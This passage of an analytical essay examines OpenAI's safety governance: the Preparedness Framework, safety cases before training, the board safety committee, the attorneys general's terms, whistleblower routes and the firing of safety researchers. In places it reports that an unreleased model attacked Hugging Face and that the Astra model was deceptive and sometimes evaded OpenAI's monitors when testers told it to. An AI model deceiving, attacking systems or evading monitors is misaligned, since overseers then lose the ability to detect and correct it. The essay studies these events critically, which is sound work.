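It is also hard to tell what role the formal process played in this decision. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, and deception counts only as evidence of whether the safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The published accounts don't mention a recommendation from the SAG. Jain's team may have been persuasive without any formal power. That is an encouraging sign about the people involved, but it gives little assurance that their successors could do the same.

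### Rules for models that nobody outside can use

The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and OpenAI's rules were weakest for unreleased models. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It also covers significant internal agents if they substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI can choose to assess a model partway through development if it expects severe risk. But below the Critical threshold, the framework doesn't generally require OpenAI to show that a training run is safe before starting it.

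This made sense when a model in training could do little except produce text, but an agent with tools can do damage before anyone has decided whether to sell it. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists loss of control among the risks it covers, but it too is mainly about models OpenAI has deployed to the public.

OpenAI has since narrowed the gap in practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers to test whether they hold.

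The post is vaguer about who makes the final decision. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every deployment in scope, so "may" could mean a weaker check, or it could be loose wording in a post that covers many small decisions. If Glaese's organisation carries out the reviews, the same executives run the training and decide whether it has gone well enough to continue.

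### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it similarly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Both definitions concern deployment, whereas OpenAI would require the argument much earlier, during training.

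Its guidelines are fairly concrete. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several:

- Developers should clean training tasks so that they don't reward cheating.
- They should track whether a model realises that somebody is testing it, and set limits beyond which the run can't continue.
- They should keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
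- A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically before harm occurs.

The main change would be in how a lab acts when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs are unsafe, and tests can establish whether a run is safe for 60% of the safe runs and 60% of the unsafe ones. If the lab continues unless it has proof of danger, 4 unsafe runs go ahead and no safe run stops. If it continues only with proof of safety, no unsafe run goes ahead, but 36 safe ones have to wait for better evidence. A lab that is short of money will feel those 36 delays immediately and may never find out about the 4 accidents it avoided.

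That cost makes it tempting to accept weak arguments. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. Someone writing a safety case on a short deadline can usually find a plausible argument for continuing. A good reviewer looks for the evidence that the author left out, and needs enough time and standing to send the document back.

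The guidelines also cover only RL training, so internal and external deployment would still depend on other rules. OpenAI had adopted part of the idea by November. According to The Insider, every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, and a system called Control Room can stop the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. The Insider doesn't say who approves the justifications. If Chen's managers do, they will have to write down their reasons for continuing, which is useful, but a researcher who thinks those reasons are bad will still have to persuade those managers.

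## The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors have authority over every manager in the company, including Altman. On 17 November 2023 they used it to dismiss him. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. This power is narrower than the board's power to remove the chief executive, and it ought to be easier to use because the company can survive a halted release. But if a chief executive ignored the committee, the directors would have to decide whether to remove them, as the board did in 2023.

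### The dismissal of November 2023

In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. More detail emerged in spring 2026 during the Musk v. Altman trial. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman of straying from the company's original mission, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and accusing him of setting his executives against one another, Fortune (2026) reports. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust him, according to Courthouse News.

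Several of the complaints were about missing or inaccurate information. Field and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, report that the former director Shivon Zilis said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT, which happened without any notice to the board. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Asked by the lawyer to assume that this allegation was true, Musk's expert witness David Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra.

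These witnesses aren't neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute, and Zilis has children with Musk. Altman testified that Musk had once insisted on complete control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May after deliberating for less than two hours. The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict doesn't establish whether the directors were right about Altman in 2023.

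The people who defeated the directors had no vote on the dismissal. Lopatto and Field report testimony that Microsoft had supplied more than 90% of OpenAI's initial investment but could only approve certain transactions and had no majority on the board. But within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow them. The staff also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

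In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior loses real authority because a subordinate knows more, but OpenAI's directors lost it because employees could leave. The company's main assets were its researchers and the computers it used, which belonged to Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. A director could believe the whole case against Altman and still conclude that OpenAI could not advance its mission if its staff left.

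The directors also gave staff so little explanation that it was hard for anyone to take their side. A board with documented examples, a successor ready and the support of a few senior researchers might have held out longer. The board would probably find it harder to dismiss the chief executive now. Investors valued OpenAI at about ten times as much in March 2026 as in late 2023, so staff with shares have more to lose. But OpenAI no longer depends so heavily on one partner, since SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon have each invested more than Microsoft.

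### From advisers to overseers

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body, making recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". Its members were Altman, the three other directors and five senior employees: the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. Six of the nine, counting Altman, therefore belonged to the management whose work the committee was reviewing.

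Two days before OpenAI announced the committee, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that an AI company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Most of the committee's members came from OpenAI's management, so it did little to address their concern.

That September, OpenAI made the group an independent board committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Altman left the committee, and OpenAI declined to comment on why. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency. The employees on the committee lost their seats, but the company's leadership would brief the committee on test results.

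### What the attorneys general secured

Until October 2025, OpenAI could have abolished the committee or changed its powers at will. A restructuring that month made that harder. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered in her state, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

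The fullest version is the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Its main terms for the committee are these:

- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the Foundation and the business gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions relating to safety and security.
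- On safety and security issues, the committee's members and the directors of the business may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but can attend all board and committee meetings of the business and receives the information its directors receive.
- The business has to provide staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

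The first of these matters most when a model has a worrying trait that the Preparedness Framework doesn't measure, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness. If management had wanted to release that model anyway, the committee could have said no.

The approval right is to be "consistent with current practice", which suggests that the committee was already approving releases before October 2025. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can only review management's decisions, so it seems to have more power in practice than OpenAI's published rules give it.

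The mission-only rule is unusual and valuable because it bars directors from voting against a delay on the grounds that it would hurt the share price, the argument that a funding round makes most tempting. A director may still argue that a late launch would leave OpenAI without the money it needs to make artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. Sutskever used a similar argument in 2023, apparently in good faith. But the rule makes directors explain how the money serves the mission, which should weed out some of the weaker arguments for launching.

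It also applies only once somebody has classified an issue as one of safety or security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose report comes from lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, notes that OpenAI has never published how it interprets those words. The directors could treat a two-week delay for more testing as a safety decision, or as a question of launch timing with some safety aspects, in which case they might feel free to count the lost revenue.

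Toner and McCauley's objection to self-governance applies less to this arrangement than to the original committee, because an outside official can now enforce part of it. Jennings's office monitors OpenAI quarterly, and she told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, praised the new structure and acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussion with the two states.

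The planned share listing will test whether these commitments last. The Foundation controls the business through a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to any amendment that materially weakens those shares' rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's separate contract will also remain in force after the listing.

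### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's sworn testimony, from the trial transcript of 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

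This is better evidence than a company statement, and "final review" suggests that models go to the committee before release. In the published passages, Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Two formal requests in the 20 months since the September 2024 reform could mean that management usually brings models to the committee only when they are ready, or equally that the committee rarely objects.

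The lack of pushback is just as ambiguous. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may request only delays that management can easily accept. Aghion and Tirole warned that a count of disputes leaves out the requests nobody dared to make. We would learn more from a delay that Altman had openly opposed and then accepted.

Kolter testified before the Hugging Face attack and Astra, so neither of the two delays he described can concern them. The evidence that the committee cleared Astra is indirect. TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, in an article that Ammon News reposted as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) and InternetUA translated into Ukrainian. If that is right, the committee must have approved Astra or at least let it through. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains at length why the safeguards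 were sufficient and never mentions the committee.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, doesn't either, although it describes a trade-off that seems well suited to review by a board committee. Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, but its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Testing can't determine how much better a model has to behave to make up for being harder to monitor. Somebody at OpenAI decided that the trade-off was acceptable, and it would be useful to know whether the committee discussed it.

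The committee's part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is equally unclear. The head of safety systems gave the public explanation (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*), and no known account credits the committee.

On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

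He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can currently verify very little about the committee itself.

### Where its information comes from

Kolter receives what the directors of the business receive, plus any further safety information that management shares with them. The weakness in the committee's right to information is that if management tells the directors nothing, he is entitled to nothing under this term. ChatGPT's release in 2022 would have been such a case, if Zilis is right that nobody told the board.

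The clause on staff and resources might help, because the Foundation could use it to ask for test logs or an hour with the person who ran the tests. But the committee has to know there is something to ask about. A director who reads in a briefing that "monitoring covered the highest-risk evaluations" would need some experience to ask which evaluations the monitoring left out.

A longer reporting line can reduce the share of warnings that reach the committee, depending on who briefs it. Suppose again that each manager passes on 80% of warnings, and that Altman briefs the committee. In 2025 a warning had to go through the head of safety systems and Altman, so the committee would have heard 64% of them. After July 2026 warnings also had to go through Glaese and Chen, so it would hear 41%. If the head of safety systems briefed the committee in person, it would hear 80% in both years, regardless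 of how many managers OpenAI added above that job.

We don't know which of these is closer to the truth, because OpenAI has said only that company leadership gives the briefings. Not For Private Gain asks how the committee learned of the failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack, and whether it did so before the attack became public. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

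The attorneys general can't easily fill the gap. California's memorandum records that Bonta relied solely on information and assurances from OpenAI. It gives him regular meetings with senior managers and with the Foundation's mission and strategy committee, but none with the safety committee.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

When Not For Private Gain published its report in early September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The Foundation can remove the directors of the business, but nine of its ten directors would have been voting on themselves or their fellow directors.

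California and Delaware had both asked for at least one more director who served only the Foundation, within a year of the restructuring. Delaware Public Media described this as a duty to add two members to the safety committee, but Delaware's own announcement refers to the Foundation's board. Christiano appears to meet this request, because he is only a non-voting observer on the business's board. California's wording calls for a "current" director. That would exclude him if it means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, but the more natural reading probably includes him.

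That leaves nine of eleven directors on both boards. If the committee has otherwise kept its members from September 2024, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, three of its five members, also help to run the business. They must sometimes help the business raise money and sometimes ignore shareholders' interests, and both duties can apply to the same launch. OpenAI has to train them every year to separate these duties. Training helps directors who want to follow the rule, but probably does little to change the habit of seeing a launch from management's side.

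Not For Private Gain also counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo matters most here because he runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer for OpenAI's models. He presumably benefits when OpenAI releases good models on time. But he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so he won't necessarily do whatever management wants.

Overlap between the boards helps because a director who sits on both hears about budgets, staffing and launch plans as they develop. A wholly separate committee might not hear about them until the model is finished. OpenAI could get much of this benefit by keeping one or two shared members on the committee and giving the majority to directors who sit only on the nonprofit board.

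### Five part-time directors

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. If each of the committee's five members spent one day a week on oversight, which would be a lot for a board committee, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee. They can't check 200 people's work in that time, so they have to choose a few questions and pursue them. That usually requires someone to read the reports beforehand and notice what has changed since the last one.

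Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff supporting the committee. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive by September. Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to provide resources. That may be too harsh, because the agreement governing this support is secret and the committee may get unannounced help from OpenAI employees. However, those employees' promotions would still depend on managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to question.

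Taylor told the court that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaigners thought this showed a worrying attitude. He had been asked about staff for safety research, which the Foundation doesn't need to duplicate, so he gave a reasonable answer to that question. But a chair who thought of oversight as the Foundation's main job would probably have mentioned the committee.

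Christiano's appointment improves the committee's expertise more than its capacity. Kolter appears to have been its only AI researcher before then, so the other members had little basis for disagreeing with him about a test. Now two members can judge the quality of an evaluation themselves. Christiano is also keeping a government post, where he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

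A small staff for the committee would cost OpenAI almost nothing. With five analysts, the committee could follow every major training run, keep its own record of management's promises, and compare each briefing with the underlying results. OpenAI's embedded assessors could do some of the same work if they reported to the committee as well as to management.

### Training and internal use

The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a committee that could only stop releases would have had no power over it. The memorandum with California is unclear about whether the committee can also halt work on unreleased models. It gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development surely includes training. It names halting as the most severe measure the committee can require, but mentions halting only "the release of models or AI systems".

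On a broad reading, the committee can require any safeguard during training, including stopping a run, and its approval right would also extend to how OpenAI trains models and uses them internally. On a narrow reading, the committee may question a training run but can stop only the launch that follows. The board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's authority and the contract that created the approval right would probably settle this, but neither has been published.

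The training pauses of 2026 don't help decide between these readings, because OpenAI described them as the company's own decisions. If the committee had no part in them, only management approved the terms on which Astra's training resumed.

Under the narrow reading, the committee would step in when a delay is most expensive and any harm from internal use has already happened. Requiring its approval before each large training run would avoid both problems, but it would demand much more of five part-time directors, who would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

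### The committee and the March 2026 handover

No public record shows that the committee approved Altman's decision to give up direct oversight of safety and security, or that anyone told it beforehand. It isn't clear that either was required, since a chief executive can usually reorganize his deputies without asking anyone. OpenAI must notify California of material changes to the committee's authority, but the handover didn't change the committee's powers. It must notify Delaware of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would normally mean changes to boards, charters and voting rights.

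The approval right might be different because it covers the business's actions relating to safety and security, which could well include deciding who hears about a failed safety test. If so, the mission-only rule also applied. The directors could then have considered whether Chen and Brockman would supervise the teams better than Altman had, but not the benefit to shareholders of freeing him to raise capital.

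Whatever the contract requires, a committee that relies on briefings from management needs to know when the people behind those briefings change. It could have asked Altman, before the change took effect:

- Who will brief us now, and can the heads of safety systems and security come to us without their new bosses?
- Do you still make the final decision on releases, or have you designated someone else?
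- How much computing power do the safety testers have today, and who can reduce it?
- If Chen wants to launch and Brockman's security staff object, who decides, and how soon do we hear about it?

The committee could have compared the answers with later events. It had good reason to ask again after Brockman took over the product organisation in April and after the July reorganisation.

The directors may have known about the change despite the public silence. Boards rarely publish their minutes, and Altman sits on both boards, so he could have told his colleagues informally. If the committee did review the change, OpenAI could say so without revealing anything confidential. Its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026, was an obvious place to do that. Kolter gave evidence under oath seven weeks after the handover, and neither The Verge's reporters nor Not For Private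 Gain mentions anyone asking him about it.

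## How staff warnings reach executives and the board

When the heads of safety and security reported to Altman, they could raise a concern with him in a routine meeting. Since March 2026 they have had to go over Chen's or Brockman's head to reach him, and since July the head of safety systems has had to bypass Glaese as well. Most people do that only in an emergency, so they have to decide that a problem is an emergency before anyone senior has helped them judge it.

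An employee whose manager won't act has other routes, each with its own weakness.

| Route | Who hears first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line management | The employee's manager | The manager may need the launch |
| Internal hotline | Usually legal or compliance staff | They may not understand a technical warning |
| A director | Someone who can help overrule executives | Directors are part-time, and may simply ask management whether the warning is true |
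| A government agency | An official with legal powers | Officials may be slow, or lack expertise |
| A public statement | Everyone | It may reveal secrets, and can cost the employee their job |

These routes help only if employees dare to use them.

### What OpenAI changed in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms. It later said it had voided them for all current and former employees, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

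That June, weeks after Leike's resignation, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked AI companies for four things:

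- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI responded that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories had already said that such "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. A hotline inside the company also meets only part of the second request. OpenAI and its staff were still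 arguing about access to independent experts in 2026.

In July 2024 whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged people from going to regulators. One alleged term made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards, according to Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for the agreements but had not received them by the start of August. OpenAI said its policy protected employees who raised issues with any government agency.

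### What California's SB 53 protects

Since January 2026 a California law, Senate Bill 53, has required some of these protections. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most of OpenAI's safety staff, but probably not a product engineer who happens to notice a problem. The rules don't cover contractors or outside evaluators.

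A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists, but doesn't have to be right.

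The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't clearly protect reports made directly to a director, and protection is even less clear for reports to Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The law's list doesn't include journalists or outside research groups either.

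Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. For OpenAI, this partly fills the gap in the committee's right to information, because Kolter is entitled to what the business's directors receive, and management can't lawfully withhold these reports from them.

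Quarterly reports can reach directors too late, however. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to the first release in 27 days. If an employee filed a report 27 days before a launch, and the launch could fall at any point in the quarter, the directors would see the report before the launch only about 30% of the time (27 days out of 91). OpenAI can forward urgent reports at once, but the law doesn't require it to.

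The high threshold is a bigger limitation. Safety staff notice missing controls more often than signs of an impending disaster. A report that nobody is monitoring a test may be among the most useful warnings a lab gets, but an employee could struggle to show that it describes a specific and substantial danger of the kind the law covers.

### Years of warnings about security

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, says they were told that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that nobody added any security protocols.

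The Times saw the emails, so this is better evidence than the employees' memories alone. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company took all such reports seriously and had internal channels for them. The warning reached people who could act, and they understood it well enough to answer but put the launch date first, so the channel doesn't seem to have been the problem. A hotline would have helped only if it had led to someone who didn't have a launch date to meet. No published account indicates whether Altman or the committee saw the emails.

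Judging the executives in hindsight can easily be unfair, because we don't know how many similar warnings were never borne out. We also can't tell from the emails what the March handover changed, since "months before" July could mean before or after it. The Times' sources said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. This supports The Information's report that Brockman took over security.

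In November, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had been taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). Its five sources said that outsiders, including foreign governments, could have obtained sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the sources said that staff often modified the sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing models, without always checking the changes for security problems.

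Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI disputes that, and told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Both descriptions may be accurate but for different years. OpenAI hired Stuckey in October 2024 and has restricted access to sensitive research. But the largest known effort came only in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one source. That was after the Hugging Face attack, and after three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI had used an Anthropic model to get into the main code repository. The board had heard the warnings years earlier, and nobody has reported what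 it did about them.

### The memo that went to the board

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker had taken details of GPT-4 from the company's internal discussions. He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*.

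OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the stated reason was that he had leaked a document by sharing it with outside researchers, but that the company also told him the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns with the board and rejected his description of its security. Executives had told the board about the hack themselves. But a director who hears about a hack from management learns that it is over and the fault has been fixed, whereas Aschenbrenner was arguing that the company remained exposed.

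If his account is right, OpenAI treated a memo to its directors as close to misconduct. Later employees would have to consider that before writing to the committee.

### When Brockman backed down

Staff have sometimes had more success when they acted together. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published by Semafor, uses internal Slack messages to describe how employees prevailed over Brockman. The account starts on 1 June 2026, when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a blog post on AI policy and politics for employees. The dispute therefore seems to have concerned OpenAI's political position more than the safety of any model.

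In this case the executive who heard the complaint had the power to act on it, and he did. OpenAI's employees had similar power in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Such pressure works when many people know and care about the problem. A warning about a dangerous test usually starts with a few people who hold restricted information, and they can't rally a thousand colleagues without breaking confidentiality rules, so OpenAI's staff could probably stop an unpopular policy more easily than an unsafe training run.

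### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch. In autumn 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

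He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to borrow more from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and to develop the science to show that a model will behave safely when unobserved before they build much more capable ones. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches. That work probably gave him a closer view than most people had of how OpenAI applies its own rules.

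OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it did so in 2026. But most of the pauses followed an incident, and Robinson's complaint was about reacting to incidents.

His essay is weaker evidence about the reporting channels because it mainly criticises the company's pace and culture rather than describing an overruled warning. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he considered staying to fight for a change of thinking but thought it next to impossible at the company's speed. He gained a large audience by leaving, but OpenAI lost an author of its safety reports who was willing to make these criticisms. The essay has led to no known change at the company.

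### Three dismissals

Robinson left shortly after OpenAI fired three safety employees: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined it.

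All three had also worked on keeping models monitorable. Current models write out much of their reasoning in a "chain of thought" that people can read for signs of misconduct. Some new designs would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, which might make it more capable and harder to supervise. In August Balesni and colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build such models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a later Journal report, says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

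On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff questioned the three and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had contracted to help with its investigation, as the suspected leaker. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired the three.

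OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October note in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The leaders added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

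The three deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The Information.

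Some evidence favours OpenAI. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recalls that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. A company determined to silence him could have acted sooner. The three researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were a nuisance. To rule that out, we would need to know what happens to less outspoken employees who use Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the app but that its use was not the only reason for the firings, while Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

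OpenAI had certainly heard their warnings about monitorability before the dismissals. Afterwards, the three wrote to the board and its safety committee, asking OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, honour its promise to embed outside assessors, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed, though Thezvi points out that they would have said so whether or not they meant it. They have acted on one point. The outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November included METR, so the dismissals did not end that relationship, as the three had feared they would.

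They may still have discouraged other employees. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is hardly neutral, and his former colleagues haven't said this publicly, although they wouldn't if he were right. An employee who doesn't believe the three could still go quiet because they are unsure which conversations are allowed.

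Under SB 53, if they could show that a protected report, such as a warning to a superior about a catastrophic risk, contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But the law doesn't protect their conversations with METR or Greenblatt.

### Secrets and outside experts

OpenAI's employees have warned the company of opposite dangers. Reuters' sources thought too many people could see its secrets, while Korbak thought METR would see too little. Both concerns are reasonable. In October, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and Hacktron had shown in July how far an outsider could get. But if a company responds by monitoring its staff's contacts more closely, it will also catch people who are seeking a second opinion about a dangerous model.

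The two aims are hardest to reconcile when the secret is itself the safety problem. An outside expert needs to know how a model reasons internally to judge whether it will remain monitorable, and the same information is very valuable to competitors. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Removing secrets still allows a discussion of whether the industry should avoid a type of design, but not a warning that OpenAI's next model has that design.

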